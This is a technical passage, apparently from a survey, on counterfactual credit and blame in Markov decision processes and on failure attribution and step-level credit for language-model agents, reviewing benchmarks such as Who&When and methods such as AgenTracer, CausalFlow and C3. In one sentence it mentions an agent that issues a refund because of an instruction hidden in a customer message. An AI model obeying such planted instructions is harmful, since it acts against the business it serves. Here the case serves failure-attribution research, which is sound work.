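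The Gumbel-max model can give odd results too. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) study environments in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. In their example, one starting state leads to outcomes 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and outcome 1 happens. Another starting state leads to outcomes 0 and 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. If the episode had started from that second state, the Gumbel-max model gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.6.

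Lally and colleagues object that outcome 2 could have happened the first time and didn't, so hindsight shouldn't make it more likely. They add a condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*, that rules this out and also stops the observed outcome from becoming less likely. It is different from the monotonicity used for penalties. The probability of outcome 2 could be anything from 0 to 1 with no assumptions, but is exactly 0.6 with stability and the new condition. That seems sensible, but all of the precision comes from the assumptions.

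### Blame under independent noise

Li and colleagues choose the redrawing model for counterfactual Shapley credit. They assume that the noise is independent for each combination of state and action, so their replay draws a new result when either changes. They argue that this assumption restricts only the causal representation, not the decision problem. A program can sample any distribution using independent random numbers, so every decision problem has a representation of this kind with the same best policy.

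Triantafyllou and colleagues defend their noise monotonicity assumption in a similar way. It doesn't restrict the environment or the agents' policies, but they acknowledge that it does restrict the counterfactuals. They rely on it to divide responsibility for the sepsis patient's failed treatment between the agents and the environment.

The argument is correct, but the representation determines the answer when assigning blame in a particular episode. Suppose the robot aims left or right with equal probability and earns 1 for a goal. Its credit is the actual return minus the average return when we redraw its aim. Half the time, the redrawn aim and the result are both unchanged. When the aim does change after a goal, the robot still always scores if aim never matters, never scores if aim always decides the result, and scores half the time if the outcome is redrawn. Its credit for the goal is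 therefore 0, 1/2 or 1/4, respectively.

| Model | Credit for a goal | Credit for a miss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always decides | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Redrawn | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Counterfactual Shapley credit gives the numbers in the bottom row whichever model is true. If the goalkeeper was going to save every shot, the method assigns blame to the robot's aim for a miss that no aim could have prevented. It assigns the aim only half the blame it deserves if the goalkeeper had picked a side.

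Independent noise makes sense for chance events that the action sets off, such as a die roll by the agent, but much less for events that were going to happen anyway, such as rain or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Including those events in the recorded state removes part of the problem, because the replay then keeps them the same when the action is changed.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

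Another option is to report the range of answers across all the models that fit. In the approach that Lally and colleagues build on, each possible value of the noise is a list of what would happen after every action in every state, and a causal model gives each list a probability. The bounds are the highest and lowest probabilities of the counterfactual among the models that match the known probabilities.

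Even three states and two actions give 3⁶ = 729 lists, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds. If the two actions can't lead to any of the same states, the bounds are the limits based on p and q above. If the actions share possible next states, stability and counterfactual monotonicity may narrow the range.

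They measured the average width of the bounds in five environments, ignoring transitions that the bounds ruled out entirely. A width of 0 means the answer is settled, and a width of 1 means the answer could be anything.

| Environment | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Grid world, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
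| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |

Lally and colleagues take the small differences between columns as a sign that their assumptions don't exclude too many models. But such small differences also mean that the assumptions do very little to settle what would have happened. The two grid worlds suggest that the predictability of the environment matters far more. The sepsis figure may be less reassuring than it looks, because a patient can have many possible next states, and a width of 0.14 is large for a state whose probability is 0.05.

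These widths apply to single steps, and the uncertainty can build up over an episode. Lally and colleagues therefore look for the actions with the best worst-case return across all the models. In the sepsis environment, the worst-case return of these actions averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for actions chosen using the Gumbel-max model. Their method was bound to win this comparison because it maximises the quantity that the test measures, but the size of the gap still shows how badly things could go if someone relies on the Gumbel-max model and it is wrong. The Gumbel-max actions sometimes had a better average return, including for one sepsis patient who had died.

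All of this assumes we know the environment's probabilities exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, cover the case where these probabilities must be estimated from recorded episodes. In the more predictable grid world, they took 100 episodes from a mediocre policy and bounded the return a better policy would have earned in each. The better policy's true average return is 333.

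| Episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

Even in one of the easier environments, with both assumptions in place, more data reduces the width from 215 towards 138 but no further. With a million episodes, over 90% of the remaining width is due to not knowing the causal model.

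Bounds can still support useful conclusions about blame. In one grid-world episode, the agent walked into a fire. Lally and colleagues searched for the fewest changes to its actions that would guarantee a given expected return under every model within the bounds. With one change, most of the alternative paths avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two, over 60% reached the goal, even under the worst-case model. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, so an investigator who trusted it could stop after finding only some of the mistakes.

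Sometimes the bounds are too wide to be useful. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* warns that they may yield no recommended decision, especially when there are many options.

### Hidden causes and faulty simulators

Logged data can also mislead when something missing from the log affected both the action and the outcome. Suppose a human operator now chooses the robot's aim. Half of the goalkeepers are weak and concede 80% of penalties, and the other half are strong and concede 20%, whichever side the robot aims for. The operator aims left against 90% of the weak goalkeepers and 10% of the strong ones. The log doesn't record who was in goal. In it, shots to the left scored 74% of the time and shots to the right 26%, although the aim makes no difference on average.

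An experiment can measure the effect of an intervention here. If we choose the aim at random, both sides score half the time. But we still couldn't say whether aiming right would have scored on a particular penalty. The three penalty models disagree about that even when nothing hidden influences the aim.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shop's stock records, where the manager's mistakes could be a hidden cause of this kind. Researchers have derived bounds for this problem too, but only on average effects, as in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025). To use them, someone has to choose a limit on how strongly the hidden cause can influence decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the bounds are manageable if a hidden cause could affect only one decision, but that if it could affect every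 decision, they grow exponentially with the number of steps and become useless after more than a handful.

Hidden causes are easier to rule out for learned agents than for human operators. If we record all of the policy's inputs, any remaining randomness in its actions comes from its own sampling, so no hidden cause can influence both its choice and the outcome. Lally and colleagues assume that there are no hidden causes when they derive their bounds, and their 2026 paper leaves the problem of hidden causes to future work.

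A learned simulator can also be wrong about the environment. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, treated by a policy that had access to all of their data. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, built a model from the remaining data, and used it to train a new policy. The model predicted that the new policy would do better than the original one, but it did much worse. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

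In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five sampled counterfactuals ended with the patient going home. The model had no glucose data, and glucose problems were rare, so it had learned that patients usually recover if their other vital signs are normal when treatment stops.

The Gumbel-max assumption didn't cause this mistake, because the same model was just as optimistic in ordinary simulations without counterfactuals. A doctor could spot the error by reading the patient's chart, and Oberst and Sontag intend people to check their method's results this way. But no chart could show that the Gumbel-max model was wrong about how the same patient's luck would have played out under a different treatment.

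### Questions that have an answer anyway

Causal models that fit the same data agree about average effects, as Mesnard and colleagues noted. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging counterfactual returns over all the episodes a policy might produce gives the ordinary expected return of the alternative policy. In all three penalty models, for example, switching from left to right doesn't change the average score. But the proportion of penalties on which switching would turn a miss into a goal is 0, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the model.

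An experimenter who can restore a saved state can estimate how actions affect the chance of success from that point by running the rest of the episode many times with each action. If an agent finishes its task in 70 of 100 runs after one action and 40 of 100 after another, the first action raises its chance of success by about 30 percentage points. This estimate has ordinary sampling error but needs no assumption about shared noise. It doesn't establish that the original run, with the same random events, would have succeeded with a different action.

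The problem also disappears when the observed outcome was certain (p = 1), because the upper and lower limits then both equal q. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* used a deterministic environment, in which the state and action fully determined the next state.

A simulator is deterministic once we fix its random seed, so replaying an episode with the same seed and a different action shows exactly what the program would have done. The program's code is the causal model, so we don't need to guess it.

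The answer still depends on how the programmer wrote the code. To simulate the penalty, a program could draw one random number r and count a goal whenever r is below 0.5, regardless of the aim. It could instead count a goal on the left when r is below 0.5 and on the right when it isn't, or draw a separate number for each side. These programs are the three models, and they produce identical statistics. The code can also affect the replay by accident. If aiming right uses one more random number than aiming left, every later chance event in the match will receive a different number, so the replay will change events unrelated to the aim. Giving each chance event its own stream of random numbers prevents this. The result is then an exact counterfactual for the simulated match, but it applies to a real match only if a real goalkeeper's luck carries over from one shot to another in the way the programmer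 chose.

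## Which step made a language-model agent fail?

*Failure attribution* means finding the step responsible for a failed run and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it. Language-model agents leave a readable transcript, so people usually look for the step by reading the transcript or asking another language model to read it. A slower method is to change a step and run the agent again.

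Suppose a customer in London asks an agent to book a hotel room for 04/03, meaning 4 March. The run has four steps.

1. The agent lists what it has to do.
2. It reads the date in the American order, as 3 April.
3. It searches for rooms on 3 April.
4. It books one.

Failure-attribution methods can identify different steps as the cause of this run's failure because they are designed to answer different questions. Most people would blame step 2, but a more careful plan could have prevented the mistake, and the customer had lost nothing until the agent made the booking.

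### Labels from experts

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require searching the web or working with files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

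The benchmark asks for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Y is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, the decisive step in a failed run τ is

t* = min { t : Y(τ) = 1 and Y(τ with the mistake at t corrected) = 0 }

This definition is counterfactual, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs. The published procedure doesn't include correcting a step and running the system again. The experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the agent, the step and the reason for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The whole process took about 84 hours.

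Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could find the labelled steps. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In binary search, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows how often each method named the right step, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

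| Method | Short runs, answer given | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer given | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Later papers often quote the result as 14%, the step-by-step method's average. Random guessing averages almost 12%, and none of the three methods beat it on short runs when they weren't given the answer. Naming the right agent was easier, and the all-at-once method averaged 53.5%. All three methods also identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in the long runs, so their mistakes matter less to someone who wants to know which part of a system to improve.

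Scores had risen a lot by October 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.0% on the short runs and 32.8% on the long ones, without access to the answers. The best earlier method in its comparison, CHIEF, scores 45.6% and 29.3%. On the long runs, that difference is 19 correct out of 58 rather than 17. CHIEF's own paper, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports 52.0% on the short runs, which would put CHIEF slightly ahead there.

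All these scores measure agreement with the experts, and nobody seems to have published a check of the experts' labels by rerunning the systems. *DoVer* (2025) comes fairly close: it intervenes on suspected errors in failed runs on questions from the same two sources as Who&When, and turns 18% to 28% of those runs into successes. But the errors it tests are ones its own method proposed, so the results don't show how many of the experts' labels are right.

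### Failures with no decisive step

Labels are easier to check by replay when a program can tell whether the goal is still reachable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers by editing a database. They counted a step as decisive if it changed the database so that even the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal.

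Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. In the others, the agent typically gave up while the task was still possible, for example by transferring the customer to a human. The researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually at or near the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step therefore matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures that did have a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

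The hotel run has no decisive step under this definition if the booking comes with free cancellation, because the agent could still cancel it and book the right night. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is step 2. Both definitions are reasonable, but a method's score under one may be a poor predictor of its score under the other. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position. Several published methods still clearly beat that rule on some benchmarks, so they must be using some of the transcripts' content.

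### Asking a reader what would have happened

Many methods prompt a language model with a counterfactual question, such as whether the run would have succeeded if step 2 had been correct. The model answers by reading the log, and nobody makes the correction, so this is still correlational attribution. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) state openly that their judge does not carry out the correction and only approximates its result by reasoning about the transcript.

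The prediction may be right, but the transcript can lack the information needed to make it. Suppose two hotel agents produce identical transcripts for the London customer. One misreads ambiguous dates 20% of the time, while the other always reads them in the American order. A judge sees the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different answers. But if each agent tried step 2 again, the first would probably get the date right, while the second would make the same mistake.

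*VERSE* (2026) re-executed recorded runs of coding agents and found that a model reading a trace could identify the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened. It concludes that finding the step requires execution.

Judges can also learn patterns unrelated to the cause of a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which errors were planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In 310 of 311 runs by a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on labels marking these errors found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

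Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. This difference is good evidence that the fine-tuned judges relied on where the reasoning stopped. It also shows that a benchmark can contain such a pattern without every judge relying on it.

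### Replacing a step with a correct one

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, find decisive errors by running the correction. An analyser model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the beginning of the run, it proposes a corrected version of each step that is supposed to fix the local error without giving away the whole solution. The system then runs again from that point. The search stops at the first step whose correction leads to success:

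t* = min { t : Y(τ) = 1 and Y(τ[t ← a′ₜ]) = 0 }

where a′ₜ is the corrected action and the arrow means that it replaces the original one. (The formula printed in the paper has success and failure the wrong way round, but its algorithm does this.)

The researchers also made new failures by corrupting a random step in successful runs. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the decisive error. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. Planted errors give reliable labels, but they may leave traces like the missing reasoning in Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao didn't audit this dataset.

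Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the labels to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Half of its reward was for naming the right agent and half was for coming close to the right step. A guess one step out still got 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps out got 14%. On Who&When, without being shown the tasks' correct answers, the model found the labelled step in 37.3% of short runs and 20.7% of long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, did about as well, with 38.8% and 19.0%.

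In one case, a team of agents misidentified the region with the highest infant formula sales. An untrained model of the same size attributed the failure to a code error at step 6, but AgenTracer-8B traced it to step 2, where another agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date. Feedback from AgenTracer-8B improved the performance of three multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. But AgenTracer-8B only reads transcripts. The reruns produced its training labels and don't test its answers about new failures.

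### Accepting any repair that works

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, give a step a *causal responsibility score* of 1 if any of three proposed repairs to it rescues the run, and 0 otherwise:

CRS(t) = maxₖ 1[ Y(τ[t ← sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾]) = 0 ], for k = 1, 2, 3

Here sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th repair that a language model proposes for step t, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds. Several steps can score 1 for the same failure. Among the repairs that work, the method selects the one that changes the fewest words.

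It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But Bonagiri and colleagues re-executed the repaired runs on only one of their four benchmarks, a set of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Failures | Repairs | How the method judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 | Model's prediction |
| Programming | 488 | 201 | Running the code |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 | Model's prediction |
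| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 | Model's prediction |

(The programming row doesn't fit the paper's other counts, which give 947 problems but 523 passes and 488 failures.) The other 354 repairs, almost two-thirds of the total, count as successes because a model predicted that they would work, which is the kind of judgement that reruns were supposed to replace. The largest improvement in the paper, from 30.8% to 61.6% accuracy on medical browsing, is also based on such predictions.

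The programming results are more convincing, although a simpler method, prompting the model to revise its own answer, repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. The simpler method may be better for someone who only wants working code, but it made larger changes, and a complete rewrite doesn't help locate the error.

### A rescue is not a cause

The hotel run shows why successful repairs can point to the wrong step. A repair to step 1 could add "the customer means 4 March" to the plan, and the agent would then book the right night. But nothing was wrong with the original plan, which leads to a correct booking whenever the agent reads the date properly. The repair works because it adds information that prevents a later mistake. Similarly, a repair to step 4 could tell the agent to confirm the date before booking.

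Under CausalFlow's rule, all four steps could therefore be responsible. Under AgenTracer's rule, only the earliest step whose correction works is responsible, which would be step 1 if the analyser put the date in the plan. The instruction not to reveal the solution makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Who&When definition avoids the problem in principle because it covers only corrections of mistakes, but someone then has to decide what counts as a mistake.

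Chance can also make a repair look successful. Suppose an agent fails half the time because of an unreliable search engine, and we reword its plan without improving it. Each rerun from the plan has a 50% chance of success, so if we try three rewordings, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will appear to rescue the run. *VERSE* counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which reduces the chance of a false rescue from 50% to 25% for each rewording. A better test would compare the success rate after rewording with the success rate of reruns that keep the original plan.

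### Letting the agent try again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, asks what happens if the agent takes the step again without any help. The method keeps everything before step t, draws a new action from the same policy, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times to estimate the effect

Δₜ = 1 − P(Y = 1 | steps before t kept, step t redrawn)

where the 1 stands for the original run, which failed. An effect of 0.8 means that the run would succeed 80% of the time if the agent started again from that step.

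The table shows how the hotel run might look under each method, for the agent that sometimes misreads dates and the one that always does.

| Method | Sometimes misreads the date | Always misreads the date |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correct replacement | Step 1 if the new plan gives the date, otherwise step 2 | The same |
| Any successful repair | Possibly all four steps | The same |
| Redrawing from the same policy | Step 2 | No step |

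Redrawing the second agent's step doesn't reveal a cause because the agent makes the same mistake again. Its developers still need to know about that mistake, and they could find it by replacing the step with a correct one. As with the agent that nearly always skipped its backups, redrawing is better at finding departures from an agent's normal behaviour than at finding mistakes it makes routinely.

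Suppose we take the agent that sometimes misreads the date and rerun it 20 times from each step. The last column gives a 95% bootstrap interval for the effect. To compute it, we repeatedly draw 20 results at random from the 20 we observed, with repeats allowed, and record how much the effect varies.

| Redrawn step | Failures out of 20 | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 5 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
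| 2. Read the date | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| 3. Search | 19 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 4. Book | 20 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

Rerunning the agent from step 1, the plan, also gives it another chance to read the date correctly at step 2. This alone would rescue about 80% of runs, so the plan can seem to matter almost as much as reading the date. The difference between 5 and 4 failures could easily be chance. Rerunning from any harmless step before the misreading would have a similar effect, so we can't locate the mistake from the size of the effect.

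Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose interval excludes zero, which he calls the *point of commitment*. Here it is step 2, because once the agent has read the date as 3 April, restarting from the search or the booking rarely helps.

But the answer can depend on the number of reruns. In the 20 reruns from step 3, the agent noticed the mistake once. If we reran it 100 times and it noticed the mistake 5 times, the effect would still be 0.05, but the interval would no longer include zero and the rule would choose step 3. Even one successful rerun proves that redrawing the step can sometimes help. Anyone using the rule should therefore decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter.

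The rule can also select a missed chance to recover instead of the original mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a date in the customer's message, then rereads the message just before booking and catches such errors half the time. When it misses the error, redrawing this check would correct the booking half the time, so the rule would select the check. Improving the check would make the agent more reliable, but the failure began when the agent misread the date.

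Shah tested the method on small synthetic models with known causes. In a three-step model where the middle step decided the outcome, the rule correctly chose that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step, which is close to the exact division of a joint failure like the lost data.

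Planted causes are a good test because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But these models are far simpler than a real agent's run, with its dozens of steps, several mistakes and chances to recover. Shah also demonstrates the method on a customer-support agent that issues a refund because of an instruction hidden in a message. The method attributes the failure to the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later step that issued it. The paper reports no results on Who&When.

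### Causal graphs from a transcript

Other methods try to trace an error through the log without rerunning anything. CHIEF uses language models to divide a run into subtasks and to record what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It links each step to the later steps that use its output. A model then describes what each subtask should have achieved, and CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks that fell short. It attributes the failure to a step that produced a faulty output from sound inputs, and it ignores errors that the agents later corrected.

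Liao and colleagues start where the failure becomes visible and trace the information behind it back through the log. They also look for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. These two searches produce at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Removing the tracing reduced accuracy on the long runs from 32.8% to 1.7%, and removing the search for loops reduced accuracy on the short runs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

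In the hotel run, such a graph would have arrows from the misread date to the search and from the search to the booking, so a reader could easily see that the error came before the booking. But a language model draws the arrows from the text, and nobody tests them by changing a step. An agent may also respond to something in its history without mentioning it, and the graph would then have no arrow for that influence.

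The improvement on Who&When may not all come from better causal reasoning. Liao and colleagues give their judge rules for dividing responsibility, such as when to blame the agent that wrote a plan and when to blame the one that carried it out. Rules like these can raise the score by matching the experts' conventions. CHIEF looks up worked solutions to similar questions in a collection built from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the questions for Who&When. CHIEF may do worse on tasks without such a collection.

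### What makes reruns difficult

Rerunning the hotel agent 20 times from each of four steps could create 80 bookings. Shah avoids this by using mock tools in the demonstrations, and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Coding agents are easier to rerun. *VERSE* starts each replay in a fresh copy of the project and uses the task's own tests to check the result.

A transcript may not be enough to restore the original situation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) treats rerunning as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but warns that hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services can make the comparison unreliable. If the hotel sold its last room between the original run and the rerun, the agent could fail even after reading the date correctly. The agent's developers could prevent this by saving a copy of the environment,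 but they would have to do so before they know that the run will fail.

Hosted models are another problem because they can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because rounding varies slightly with the other requests the provider processes at the same time. Shah therefore reported how often a replay reproduced the recorded actions, and found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, repeated them exactly. Redrawing a step requires the same model but not an exact repeat. If the provider has updated the model since the failure, the reruns show what the new version would do.

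The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the run. If we redraw each of n steps K times and every rerun continues to the original length, the agent has to take K × n(n + 1)/2 new steps. With K = 20, that is only 200 steps for the hotel run, but more than 170,000 for a run of 130 steps, the longest in Who&When. Reading a run takes far less computation, so a sensible compromise is to choose a few candidate steps by reading and then rerun only those. Testing four candidates 20 times each would take at most 10,400 new steps in the longest run, although the reruns couldn't find the cause if the reader had left it off the list.

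## Does running the counterfactual give better credit for training language-model agents?

Training an agent requires the same judgement as diagnosing a failure, but for every step of thousands of runs. The usual reward is a single number at the end of a run, such as 1 if the agent booked the right hotel room and 0 if it didn't. The training algorithm has to use this number to determine which steps to make more likely.

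GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for training language models, gives every step the same credit. It runs the same task several times, and every token in a run receives

(U − Ū) / s

where U is the run's reward, Ū is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the hotel agent attempts the London booking five times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so everything in a successful run gets a credit of 1.22 and everything in a failed run gets −0.82. If one run failed because the agent misread the date, its sensible plan is penalised as heavily as the misreading.

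As with REINFORCE, much of this averages out, because sensible plans also appear in successful runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs. But agents' runs can be very long. In one software-engineering setup the survey cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so one bad turn could bring the same penalty on 63 others.

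### Predicting an alternative or running it

To give each step its own credit, we need to know how the run would have gone with a different step. A critic can predict this from past runs. Once trained, it takes little computation to use, but its predictions can be wrong in ways that more runs from the same point wouldn't reveal. We can also run a *continuation*, in which the agent takes the alternative step and carries on to the end. This gives a real outcome, but it takes more computation and the outcome depends partly on luck.

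Many critics predict only the value of a situation, so they give the same number to every message an agent might write next and can't rank them. Ranking them requires a critic that also takes the proposed message as input.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trace Is the State* that researchers who train teams of language models mostly use critics taken from robotics and games, where returning to an earlier moment can be hard or impossible. A team that communicates only through text can often return to an earlier moment by reloading the text. Their method, C3, does this for each message it assigns credit to.

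Suppose a team has two agents. A Reasoner writes a plan for solving a maths problem, and an Actor reads the plan and writes the solution. C3 samples several plans from the Reasoner for the same problem and has the Actor solve the problem several times with each. A plan's credit is its average return minus the average for the other plans:

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} Q̂ₖ

where n is the number of plans and Q̂ⱼ is the average return after plan j. (If the plans have different numbers of continuations, the second average is weighted by those numbers.) If four plans lead to 3, 2, 2 and 1 correct solutions out of 4, the best plan gets 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33, the worst gets −0.33, and the other two get 0.

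This credit is an unbiased estimate of the plan's advantage if a rerun from the saved text behaves like a rerun from the original situation. For any message a, that means

P(what follows | do(message = a), saved text) = P(what follows | do(message = a), complete state)

Chen and colleagues' maths teams meet this condition because each agent's input consists only of the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions, all of which the system saves. Other systems can meet it by also saving tool results, memory contents and the decisions about which agent acts next. If part of the environment is truly random, drawing it again adds noise but no bias. Bias is possible if something that affects the outcome, such as whether a hotel still has a room, is neither saved nor redrawn properly.

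Chen and colleagues call C3's credit "exact", meaning that its only error is sampling error. It still estimates an average over fresh random outcomes, so it is interventional, like COMA's. A good plan gets positive credit even in a run where the Actor would have solved the problem with any plan.

### Deleting an agent

Another way to credit the Reasoner is to delete its message and see how well the Actor does alone, as in the earlier example of the Thinker and the Solver. This measures the value of having a plan at all, while C3 measures whether this plan was better than others the Reasoner might have written.

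Suppose the Actor succeeds 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time with a typical plan. A poor plan that leads to success 50% of the time gets credit of +0.1 from the deletion test and −0.1 from C3. This difference of 0.2 is the same for every plan the Reasoner could write for this problem, so it doesn't change their ranking. Running the deletion test more times won't remove the difference.

Chen and colleagues call this difference a bias, which is correct if the goal is to estimate the plan's advantage. But it does not bias the policy gradient, because it acts as an ordinary baseline. It matters most for comparing credits between agents or steps, since each can have a different offset.

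They measured the offset on 150 maths problems, using a team with a third agent that checks the solution. In 52 cases, the sampled plans differed in value and the final answer depended on the plan more than usual. Deleting the plan in these 52 cases lowered the return by only 0.02 on average, but the middle half of the results ranged from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.19. Each result comes from a limited number of runs, so part of this spread is probably sampling noise.

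### Which method ranks plans better?

To compare continuations with a critic, Chen and colleagues collected 500 problems with four plans each and ran the Actor four times with every plan. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained the critic on 400 of the problems to predict each plan's average return. On the other 100, they ran the Actor 16 more times with every plan to get a more accurate reference ranking.

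C3's ranking from four continuations per plan had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 was close to the best result measurable with this reference. These averages exclude problems where all the plans tied, and the comparison between C3 and the critic covers 79 problems.

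This is good evidence that the continuations carried information the critic had missed. The reference came from fresh runs, so C3 wasn't checked against the same runs it had used to rank the plans. Giving the critic two or four times as many training runs didn't close the gap. However, the critic was a small text-reading network, and a larger one might do better. The comparison also favours C3 by measuring only accuracy, since C3 used 16 runs to rank each set of plans and the critic used none.

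### How many continuations are enough?

Once the plans have been sampled, the remaining error comes from luck in the continuations. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of a plan's estimated credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where B is the total number of continuations, divided equally among n plans, and σ² is the variance of the return between runs with the same plan. If the team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. With 4 plans and 16 continuations, the variance is 0.25 × 16 / (16 × 3), or 0.083, and the standard error is about 0.29.

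The best plan in the earlier example had an estimated credit of 0.33, which is barely larger than the standard error. If all four plans were equally good, a given plan would still get a credit at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to half of the credit would take 48 continuations for a credit of 0.33 and more than 500 for a credit of 0.1.

For a reward of 0 or 1, σ² is at most 0.25. On the two-agent team it averaged about 0.09, because the team nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. That gives a standard error of about 0.18.

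The formula doesn't include the number of agents, and the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted amount in teams with 2 to 10 steps. But this doesn't mean C3 works equally well for long chains. The table shows the results of crediting the first message in each workflow, with four alternatives and four continuations of each. Reliability is the average rank correlation between credits from the odd-numbered and even-numbered continuations.

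| Workflow | Variance between messages' true values | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

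On the ten-agent chain, the ranking was essentially random, mainly because the choice of first message hardly mattered. The first agent only restates the problem, and nine others work on it afterwards. Matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take roughly fifty times as many continuations. These figures cover only the first step, so later messages in the same chain could be easier to rank.

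### Training with C3

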